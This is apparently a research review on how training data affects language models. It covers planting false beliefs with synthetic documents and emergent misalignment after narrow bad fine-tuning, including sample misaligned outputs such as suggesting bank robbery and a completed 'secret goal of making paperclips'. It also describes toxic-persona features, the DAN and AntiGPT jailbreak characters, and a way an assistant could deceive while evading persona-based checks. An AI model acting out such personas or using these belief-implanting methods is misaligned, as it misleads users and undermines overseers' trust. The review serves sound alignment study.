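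Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and greatly strengthened the model's belief in a false claim by making the documents consistent with a world where the claim was true and by stating it more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. Many paraphrases of one text easily changed the model's answers to direct questions, but changing its answers on related subjects took a wide variety of documents. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts between claims by how often each one appears.

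### Real people and invented ones

Training on invented worlds can also affect what a model says about things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this reality drift. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents describing an AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself or caring strongly about animal welfare. They gave the models prompts like "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability of "real" as the next word.

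Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real before the fine-tuning and 55 per cent afterwards. Its figure for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3 to 53 per cent. Nutter and colleagues summarised such changes by subtracting the average for fictional or invented things from the average for real ones. A model that told them apart perfectly would have a gap of 100 points.

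| Model and training | Real minus newly invented | Real minus famous fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unchanged | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned after post-training | 31.4 | 38.6 |
| Grafted | 69.7 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unchanged | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Fine-tuned after post-training | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Grafted | 66.1 | 81.2 |

Grafting is their remedy. They train on the base model instead, and then add the change in its weights to the post-trained version of the same model:

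θ_grafted = θ_post + Δ

where Δ is the change that the documents made to the base model. The grafted models accepted the entities in the documents at least as firmly and lost much less of the distinction between real and invented.

Some of the drift in the table could come from a new habit of continuing with "real". Real people already score near the top of the scale, so a general bias towards the word would raise only the other groups' scores. But probes on Qwen3-14B's activations also showed the gap narrowing, from 30.0 to 9.7 points, mostly because real things looked less real. Both measures show the model separating the groups less well, but they differ on which group moved.

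The kind of document also matters. When Nutter and colleagues implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B instead of the unusual habits, the gap between real and newly invented things fell only to 67.4. A marker at the start of each document, like the one Slocum's team used, removed much of the drift on average across the four habits they tested, but it also weakened the habits.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build a single model that would accept any claim placed in a special slot at the start of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims, with each document's claim in the slot, and mixed in other text so that the model would behave normally when the slot was empty. The trained model kept most of Qwen3-8B's original ability to tell real entities from famous fictional ones and from newly invented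 ones, whereas models of the same size fine-tuned on one claim each lost it.

When the method was scaled up to 10,000 training claims, the share of answers that acted on a new claim without citing the prompt was 0.86, compared with 0.09 for the original model. The new claims came from the same generator as the training ones, which probably helped. The model also abandoned claims more easily than Slocum-style models when a user pushed back.

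The slot works rather like a frame. It already contains the claim, so the document that follows is easier to predict and there is less need to store the claim in the weights, as with pretence. But this protection depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Sutradhar and Roger tried three rates with the same documents and the same frame. At the lowest, the model acted on the false claims only when they were in the slot. At double or quadruple that rate, it also began to act on them when the slot was empty.

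### Does quoting a lie teach it?

The experiments on warnings show that a model can learn to act on a claim even when the training text includes a statement that the claim is false. Researchers have tested only some of the ways a lie can appear in a text, so these experiments don't settle whether Victor's lie makes the model more likely to treat the mushrooms as safe.

| What the model trains on | Closest experiment | Finding |
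|---|---|---|
| A claim stated at length, with a warning that it is false | Slocum and colleagues, directly | Warnings helped mainly with absurd claims |
| A claim attributed to a liar | Joshi and colleagues, with labelled agents in a toy world | False answers stayed with untruthful agents when the agents formed clear groups |
| A claim inside a well-known novel | Nutter and colleagues, with documents unrelated to the novels | Fictional characters became more "real", and much less so with grafting |

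A warning leaves most of a document unchanged, and the rest, read alone, looks like an honest author's account of why 450°F is the right temperature. A quotation attributed to a liar, by contrast, is part of the text's own account. In the dinner scene, the reader learns that the mushrooms are deadly before Victor speaks, and Ines contradicts him afterwards, so training on the scene also pushes the model towards the truth. Slocum and colleagues found that documents implanted a claim poorly when they were inconsistent with it, which suggests that the dinner scene would be a very poor way to teach a model that death caps are safe.

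A scene in which the liar goes unchallenged would be more likely to teach the model his lie. A reader might need the rest of the novel to find out that he was lying, and a model trained on a stretch from the middle might never see the exposure. Joshi's results suggest that the model could still be less likely to treat the lie as true if something in the passage marked the speaker as a liar. However, this is a large extrapolation from a toy setting in which every equation names its agent.

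Well-known novels are different again, because the model may recognise the book. Dies and colleagues found that, in prompts, statements from familiar fiction disturbed models' factual answers less than statements about unfamiliar invented places. No experiment here trained a model on a famous novel and then tested its claims about the world. Nutter's figures for Harry Potter show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to tell which characters are fictional, but not that training on the books does so.

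These experiments also differ greatly from pretraining. In Slocum's main runs, half of all the documents, about 20 million tokens, supported one false claim. The rest were ordinary web pages, included to preserve the model's normal behaviour, not to contradict the claim. The model usually began to accept the claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. To match the lower figure with stories like Victor's, a corpus would need 2,000 texts that treat the same mushroom as safe, and few field guides that contradict them.

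On the other hand, even 10,000 such documents would be less than a millionth of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. Some popular myths must appear that often. If the number of repetitions matters more than their share of the corpus, a model could learn to treat a myth as true in pretraining even when the proportion is too small for anyone to notice, though most popular myths also attract corrections.

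The order of training also matters. Slocum's model had already learned what warnings mean before it was trained on the documents, yet the warnings had little effect on plausible claims. A model in pretraining has to learn what "myth" and "allegedly" mean from the same text that contains the myths. But it also gets far more examples in which those words help to predict what comes next than training on one claim can provide.

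The closest existing experiment comes from Nutter and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-14B's base model on documents about an AI system that cares about animals, mixed with ordinary web text, and then put it through a small version of post-training. The finished model accepted the entities in the documents as real with a probability of about 95 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for a model that had not seen the documents. For invented entities that the documents never mentioned, the probability rose by only 5 points. The documents' claims therefore survived post-training with little wider confusion about what is real. But every document presented its claims sincerely, so the experiment does not show how a base model would treat the same claims from a liar.

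## How quoted villains bear on an assistant's behaviour

Even if Victor's scene doesn't teach a model that death caps are safe, it teaches the model a little about how poisoners reassure people, what they want, and what else they might do. The worry is that an assistant might later draw on this when it answers a user.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues explain how this could happen with what they call the persona selection model. The argument has four steps:

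1. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of speaker, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Some of these personas are villains.
2. Post-training selects one persona, the assistant, and refines it, for example by making it more knowledgeable and helpful.
3. Each further training example is evidence about the assistant's character. Training on a reply raises the weight of the personas that would probably have given it and lowers the weight of the others.
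4. If the assistant's replies in training are bad in one narrow way, weight moves to personas that are bad in many ways, and the assistant starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule to training data. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant could be a sound expert (probability 0.98), a careless adviser (0.015) or a malicious one (0.005). Asked about car brakes, the expert gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, the careless adviser 30 per cent and the malicious one 80 per cent.

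| Harmful answers in training | Expert | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 3 | under 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

After three harmful answers in a row, a malicious adviser is a more likely explanation than a careless one, because careless people are usually right. A malicious adviser would lie about mushrooms as well as brakes, so making that explanation more probable also affects answers to questions that the training never covered.

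Marks and colleagues call the strict version of this idea "fine-tuning = conditioning". They think it is somewhat too strong, partly because post-training also creates some internal features that the base model lacks.

They credit the general picture to Andreas, Hubinger and colleagues, and Shanahan and colleagues. They also credit two pseudonymous writers, janus and nostalgebraist. Shanahan and colleagues took the word "simulator" from janus's 2022 essay, and nostalgebraist wrote the 2025 essay "the void".

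The model also covers cases that don't involve villains. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a language model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the language model answered in German, although its training included no examples of German replies. In another experiment, a language model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names is probably writing in the nineteenth century, when that was true.

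Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model completed the phrase with "making paperclips", then gave the user a harmless answer. Paperclips are a common goal for fictional runaway AIs in discussions of AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal.

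The example shows where the model gets a secret goal when it has to supply one. It is much weaker evidence that the assistant has such a goal, because the researchers wrote the words saying it had one. A model asked to finish Victor's sentence would be in a similar position.

### Bad advice in one subject

The main evidence for step 4 is emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in many areas after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code.

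Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in their 2025 paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 questions on other matters. A second model graded the replies, marking them as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

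Training on each set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than wear away a model's safety training.

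They also tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model received only a score, with higher scores for worse advice, and it still became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may be drawing on something already present in the model. Some of the written reasoning referred to a "bad boy persona", or to AntiGPT and DAN, characters that users invent to get chatbots to break their rules.

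### From 2.1 million features to ten

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations at each token as a sum of a few items from a long fixed list:

h ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ

Here h is the list of activations, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, with 64 active at any one token. It was trained on the base model's activations over pretraining text, so the features describe what the network had learned before post-training.

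They then narrowed the list in three stages:

1. They ran the original and the misaligned models on the 44 questions and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 in turn, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token: h′ = h + α dᵢ. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned replies.
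3. They tried 15 values of α for each of the 40, used the largest that left no more than 10 per cent of replies incoherent, and ended up with the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of the ten, which they named "toxic persona", had the tenth-largest rise in activation of all 2.1 million features. When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, the model answered like a cartoon villain. When offered one wish, it asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Turning the feature down in the misaligned models reduced misalignment. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one.

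Steering in both directions is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the behaviour, but it can't show that fine-tuning works through this feature alone. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how training activates the feature. They found that turning it up in the original model lowered the loss on all the sets of wrong advice and raised it on almost all the correct ones. Since training reduces loss, this may explain why training on bad advice strengthens the feature.

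Wang and colleagues quickly repaired the model they had trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it again on secure code. After 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples, only 0.1 per cent of its replies were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps.

The repair may have been less thorough than these figures suggest. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic-persona feature didn't return to its original level. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully disappeared after 180 steps.

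### Whose words activate the feature

Wang and colleagues searched web text for the passages that activate the toxic-persona feature most, and found mainly quotations from morally questionable people. One example is a conversation in which two German airmen joke about the mansions they fired on in the Second World War. Another is a news item that covers an Australian award for sexist remarks and quotes a slogan about rape that won students a prize.

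These villains are real people, and the writers who quoted them were not recommending what they said. So a model can apparently learn a feature for a bad speaker from text whose author rejects him, as the mixture account of speakers would predict. The feature follows the speaker's character and stays active despite the author's disapproval in the surrounding text.

Much of the rest of the list also involves words that their writer doesn't stand behind. Five of the other nine descriptions mention fiction or reported speech, such as "sarcasm in fiction" and "conflict in fiction", and another is for long passages of sarcastic bad advice. These descriptions are rough because they come partly from a language model that labelled the features.

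In chat data, the toxic-persona feature was most active on requests for a transgressive character. Its peak activation separated prompts that describe such a character from harmless ones with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The feature is therefore active in quotations of bad people, in requests to play one, and in the assistant after training on bad advice.

### Traits and the assistant's place among them

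*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, looked for personas without starting from a misaligned model. As Marks and colleagues summarise it, the study found directions in a model's activations for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. System prompts, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning data could all move a model along the same direction, which fits the idea that prompting and fine-tuning both select from one stock of personas. Chen and colleagues also broke the direction for "evil" into finer features, such as "psychological manipulation" and "insults", which are active on pretraining passages that illustrate them.

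In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that runs from assistant-like characters to very different ones. The assistant sits near one end, close to helpful, professional human types. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent those human types, so post-training seems to have moved the assistant to a region that had already formed in pretraining. Steering a model away from the assistant end seemed to make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, had a similar but milder effect without any steering.

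Marks and colleagues warn that this type of research may be biased towards their view, because features inherited from pretraining could be easier to interpret than features created in post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find the inherited ones.

### Tracing the features to web pages

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, and then asked what kind of text the features come from. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' replies misaligned.

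Steering worked here too, but its effect varied greatly between models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature that responds to attempts to make a chatbot "uncensored" or "evil" produced misaligned replies 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent from fine-tuning. The best feature in Qwen2.5 7B produced them only 16 per cent of the time. About four in five of the features that the researchers had picked as promising did not produce misaligned replies, but features picked at random from the same pool did far worse, so the labels are informative.

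Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web pages from Olmo 3's training corpus by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top pages included fan-site descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces.

Next they tested whether such pages could cause the misbehaviour. They lightly edited high-ranking pages into pairs of a user's request and an assistant's reply, and fine-tuned three of the models on these pairs. In a separate version, GPT-4o mini used each page only as a starting point for a new request and reply.

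| Fine-tuning data | Highest share of misaligned replies | Incoherent replies in that run |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages, lightly edited | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New pairs based on the same pages | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| New pairs based on random pages (Gemma 3) | 4.0% | not given |

The human-written pages barely made the models misaligned, but they made many replies incoherent. The machine-written pairs produced clearer misalignment, though still much less than the harmful advice had. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may only attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, rather than create a new one. If so, a page about a villain would give the model the character, and an example of the assistant acting like a villain would link that character to the assistant. The researchers can't yet say whether the two results differed because of the format or because of something about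 model-written text.

Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written insecure code and wrong answers to mathematics questions. The toxic-persona feature hardly changed, and misalignment was below 1 per cent in the runs that stayed coherent. The persona selection model can explain this, because people who get their sums wrong are usually trying to get them right. Their mistakes are therefore evidence of the careless adviser, not the malicious one suggested by GPT-4o's deliberately wrong answers. But the human-written text also differed in other ways, including a style unlike the model's own, so the explanation needs a direct test.

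### A persona that precedes the fine-tuning

If fine-tuning selects from existing personas, a researcher should be able to find the relevant one before any bad training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried this on Qwen2.5-14B, an open post-trained model. The model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker.

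Nadaf did this in four unrelated subjects and found largely the same few directions in each. The overlap between subjects was 0.51 on a scale where random directions would score under 0.001. Two experiments then tested what the directions do:

- **Removal.** Nadaf fine-tuned the model on harmful data while deleting these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned replies fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Deleting the same number of random directions changed nothing.
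- **Injection.** Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned replies up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

The removal result is weaker than it looks, because removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour of giving bad advice, so it had nothing to generalise from. The directions also come from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining created them. Nadaf worked alone and studied one model of modest size.

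### The Waluigi conjecture

Cleo Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect*, discussed earlier for its claim that conversations drift towards a character's opposite, also conjectures that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to make the model show the exact opposite. Nardo reasons partly that specifying a character mostly means specifying its details, so once a model has an honest, rule-following assistant, turning it into a dishonest rule-breaker takes only a small change. Another part of the reasoning is that characters in stories who loudly insist on their honesty often turn out to be liars, and texts that state a rule often go on to show someone breaking it.

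Some of the findings above fit this pattern. AntiGPT, a character defined as ChatGPT's opposite, appeared in the output of misaligned reasoning models. The harmful fine-tuning that Vetter and colleagues studied weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity, and strengthened features for jailbreak characters.

None of these experiments was designed to test Nardo's conjecture, but one comparison by Wang and colleagues bears on it. If safety training made the opposite behaviour easier to bring out, the ordinary GPT-4o should have become more misaligned than the version without safety training. After fine-tuning on written answers, the two were about equally misaligned. After reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training was substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. These results are some evidence against the conjecture, although it was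 mainly about what users can bring out with prompts, and Wang and colleagues changed the models' weights.

A direct test would train a model to have one good property, such as politeness, and measure how long a prompt it takes to bring out rudeness before and after the training. It would also measure this for an unrelated fault, such as dishonesty, because the training might make all bad behaviour easier or harder to bring out.

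### A villain who still cares about fairness

If a misaligned model has simply switched to playing a villain, it should answer questions about right and wrong as a villain would. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard set of 30 items that ask people to rate moral considerations from 0 to 5, covering care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

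Costa and Vicente had three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3, rate care, fairness and other moral areas while playing each of eight toxic characters, such as a corrupt gang enforcer, a vengeful prison guard and a ruthless hedge-fund executive. The characters rated care and fairness low. Costa and Vicente then fine-tuned the models on insecure code and had them answer as themselves. The misaligned versions rated care and fairness highly, and most rated the other areas highly too. None of the eight characters produced that pattern of ratings.

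Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep personas apart, which they call persona-model collapse. Their main evidence comes from models answering a questionnaire in the role of 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent. Across four model families, the same character also answered the same question much less consistently when asked repeatedly.

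They looked inside Qwen3 as well, by recording its activations for 1,000 characters and measuring how many directions the differences among them fill:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the amount of variation along one direction. PR is 10 if ten directions carry equal variation and 1 if one direction carries it all. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave PR unchanged. At the final layer, the misaligned model's PR was 10.5 per cent below the original's, and most of that drop did not occur in a model trained on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point.

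Harmless fine-tuning also produced much of the behavioural change. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48 per cent and reduced the stability of repeated answers by 60 per cent on average, compared with 75 per cent for insecure code. In these figures, the damage specific to harmful data is real but considerably smaller than the headline numbers.

The questionnaire result also depends on the kind of villain. All eight toxic characters are openly cruel and would say so, but Victor, a poisoner who needs his guests' trust, would give care and fairness the highest rating. So might the persona behind a model that has learned to pass off insecure code as good work. Costa and Vicente didn't test a character who lies about his values. But a skilled liar should give the same false answers each time, which doesn't fit well with the unstable answers in role-play.

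### Rival explanations

Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both switch to a darker persona and lose some of its ability to tell personas apart. Nadaf contrasts the persona account with another rival explanation, in which the model infers nothing about character. On this view, training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and the wider misbehaviour is a side effect because some of those weights also affect other behaviour.

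| Explanation | What bad training changes | A result that fits | A result that doesn't fit easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch of persona | The weight on villains the model already knows | Steering one feature causes or suppresses misbehaviour | Misaligned models still rate care and fairness highly |
| Collapse of personas | The ability to keep characters distinct | Ratings in role-play become extreme and unstable | About 120 good examples nearly restore good behaviour |
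| Side effect of training | Weights that happen to serve several tasks | Even ordinary chat data pushes towards misaligned answers at first | The shared persona directions exist before the bad training |

Nadaf's evidence on the last of these is mixed. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material for a security course. Only the implied intent differed, so this favours the persona account. But a first step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed the model further in that direction than insecure code did. And when Nadaf fine-tuned for longer and had a grader judge the replies, the model trained on the teaching version was, if anything, more misaligned than the other.

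Other researchers explain the spread by geometry. According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found that fine-tuning data tends to cause the problem when its features lie close to harmful ones in the model's activations. Costa and Vicente cite work by Li and colleagues, who could predict which questions would get harmful answers from each question's distance from the centre of the training data. Prompting a model to play an evil character gave a different pattern, which weighs somewhat against the idea of a general switch to an evil persona. But pretraining on villains who do many bad things could itself have produced this closeness, so the two accounts may partly describe the same facts.

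*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) identifies a gap in the persona selection model. The theory predicts a shift towards bad characters, but not how coherent the resulting character will be or whether it can account for everything the language model does. Wang's results suggest that the answer is often complicated, since different sets of bad advice produced different mixtures of misbehaviour and no single feature reproduced any of them. The toxic-persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did lead to factual errors.

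Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona account is and whether it will still hold as developers make post-training longer and more intensive. They describe a case in which an assistant deceives people although none of its personas is lying. Suppose a model has learned two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the assistant to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could portray an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, a search for lying personas would find none, because the deception is in the rule for choosing between Alice and Bob.

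### What removing the quotations would do

Experiments on the toxic-persona feature show that a direction in the network affects the assistant's conduct, and that quotations from bad people activate this direction strongly. They don't establish that the model learned the direction from those quotations, or that deleting the quotations would have prevented the misaligned behaviour. For example, a model's feature for danger might respond most to shipwrecks even if the model learned it mainly from safety leaflets.

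Another reason strongest activation is a poor guide to influence is that it picks out extremes. Millions of mildly nasty comments could shape the feature more than a few hundred memorable villains, but they would never reach the top of the list. Vetter and colleagues describe their tracing as correlational. They also used a stand-in corpus, because the developers of their four models have not published the training data.

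Even if the quotations did shape the feature, a model trained without them could learn much the same character from other text. Histories of atrocities, court judgments and articles about manipulative partners all describe bad people, often without quoting them. In the dinner scene, readers learn more about Victor from the narrator's statement that he picked the mushrooms to poison his guests than from his own line.

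A model without a villain character to draw on might still learn to give the bad advice in some other way. Wang and colleagues found ten features that could produce misbehaviour, several of them for sarcasm, and training on harmful advice would still strengthen whichever of these remained. Marks and colleagues point out that networks can learn goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as game-playing systems have done through reinforcement learning without any human examples.

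The direct experiment would be to train the same model from the start with and without the quotations, give both versions the same post-training, and then fine-tune both on bad advice. Vetter and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to add or filter such documents during pretraining. Other researchers have begun to change pretraining data in related ways, but to isolate the effect of quotations they would have to cut the villains' lines and keep the narrators' accounts of them.

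## Marking speakers and training on one speaker's lines

Removing every villain's lines from a corpus of novels would be hard because novels don't label their speakers consistently. Chat logs label each turn as the user's or the assistant's, and developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's turns. Chat data therefore gives some idea of what happens when a model processes several speakers' lines but is trained on only one speaker's.

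### Which tokens count

A chat template is a fixed format for marking the turns in a conversation. A marker before each turn names the speaker, and often another after the turn shows that it is over.

Loss masking leaves some of the tokens out of the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which describes the Tülu family of open models, gives a common version of the rule:

loss = −Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | earlier tokens)

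Here tⱼ is the token at position j. The mask mⱼ is 1 for tokens between the assistant's marker and the next user marker, and 0 for all others.

Suppose a user asks, "Are the pale mushrooms by my shed safe?" and the assistant answers, "No. They may be death caps." After the template adds its markers, the tokens count as follows.

| Part of the text | Does the model read it? | Does it count towards the loss? |
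|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Yes | No |
| The question | Yes | No |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Yes | No |
| The answer | Yes | Yes |
| Marker that ends the assistant's turn | Yes | Usually, so that the model learns to stop |

The question still affects training, because the model uses it to predict "No" and training adjusts the weights that process it. Masking only stops training from directly making the question itself more likely. If Victor were the user in a chat log and wrote "They are safe", the model would learn how an assistant should reply to him. It would not be directly trained to write his line, whereas it is when the line appears in a novel.

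Developers extend the rule to assistants that use tools, such as a web browser. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) recommends training on the assistant's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and masking everything the tools return, including web pages. Otherwise, the model learns to make up tool results. Masking tool results also excludes the words of a poisoner quoted on a page the assistant opens.

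The usual reasons for masking have little to do with character. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that scoring the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them.

### Scoring the user's lines too

Several groups have tested whether masking is worth doing. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) scored the user's text as well as the reply, leaving out only the template's markers. This helped most when the training set was small or paired long instructions with short replies. On one such dataset, a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's 9.8 per cent of the time, up from 4.4 per cent. On LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples, the rate hardly changed (33.1 and 32.9 per cent). They attribute the gains to less overfitting, since the model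 has more text to fit than a few short replies. They don't propose the method as a general replacement for masking.

A developer can also give the user's tokens a partial weight. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on prompts and replies:

loss = −(1/N) · [λₚ · Σ log p(prompt tokens) + λᵣ · Σ log p(reply tokens)]

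N is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. Ordinary masking sets λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1, and setting both to 1 gives the loss used in pretraining. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, ordinary masking never had the best average score, and setting both weights to 1 had the best score once.

These counts are less damning than they sound, because each combination had 35 settings, and if the weights made no difference, any one setting would come out best in only about 0.4 of the 15 combinations by chance. The size of the gains is better evidence. The best setting beat ordinary masking by more than 10 per cent in six combinations and by less than 5 per cent in the other nine. Even these figures somewhat overstate the gains, because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best weights on the same benchmarks they used to report the gains.

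The benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so they don't show whether a model trained on users' lines becomes more like a user. The closest evidence is Shi's combined score for truthfulness, toxic language and ethical judgement. Training on the user's text raised this score on four of seven datasets and lowered it on three. But the users in these datasets mostly set tasks, and a dataset full of abusive users could give a different result.

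Training on only one side of a conversation can also improve instruction following. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models learned to follow instructions after training on replies alone. In many of Chatterjee's runs, models trained only on the prompts also followed instructions better than the base model. Pretraining seems to have taught the models how questions and answers go together, so training on either side brings out some of that knowledge.

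### Training a model to be the user

Some researchers reverse the mask and train the model on the user's turns instead of the assistant's. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, and UserLM learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce a special token when the user would have left.

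The usual alternative is to tell an assistant to play a user. Naous and colleagues compared the two approaches in several tests. In one, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A simulator failed if it answered its own question.

| Model writing the user's turns | Stayed in the user's role (%) | Detector's confidence that a person wrote it (%) | Score for ending conversations at the right point (0 to 100) |
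|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to play a user | 38.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to play a user | 80.2 | 0.04 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, told to play a user | 63.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| UserLM, 8 billion parameters | 94.0 | 80.2 | 63.5 |
| Real users | not given | 90.2 | not given |

The role test is a little harsh, since a real person might guess at the answer if pressed, and there is no human score to compare with. But the other two columns support the same conclusion. An assistant playing a user still writes like an assistant and rarely ends the conversation.

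User models trained from a base model predicted real users better than those trained from an assistant. Among models that started as assistants, the larger one did worse, with a perplexity of 27.3 compared with 18.5 for the smaller. Naous and colleagues conclude that a base model is neutral and that developers can train it towards the user or the assistant role. Their results also suggest that training for one role makes the other harder to learn.

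GPT-4o solved 74.6 per cent of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but some of the drop may come from UserLM's own faults. It is a small model, and they had to add rules to control its noisy output. In 44 per cent of cases, it also made demands that weren't part of the task. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training larger user models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In that training, the loss includes the marker that ends each user turn, so that the model learns where a user stops.

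### One policy or several

An assistant trained on one speaker's lines can still write other speakers' lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat template. Instead of writing a poem, it continued as though the request were a line in the source file of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. In another case, a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a programming placeholder, and the model replied with more lines of a Python script. Anthropic's template labels the turns with ordinary words that also appear in programs calling its models, so the model could treat the input as a conversation or as code.

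These examples suggest that the template selects the assistant's policy and that much of the base model's range remains available without it. But post-training also changes how the model writes other speakers. In the coin-flip test described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result the assistant would prefer, even when finishing a user's message. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a user's turn is very unlike anything in Claude's post-training. The bias must therefore have spread from training on other text.

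Two of the explanations already given are that the assistant's traits have leaked into the other speakers and that the model now predicts events that suit the assistant. An experiment could separate them by using a message in which a program prints the result of the flip. A printout has no speaker who could share the assistant's traits, so a bias that remained there would be evidence against the first explanation.

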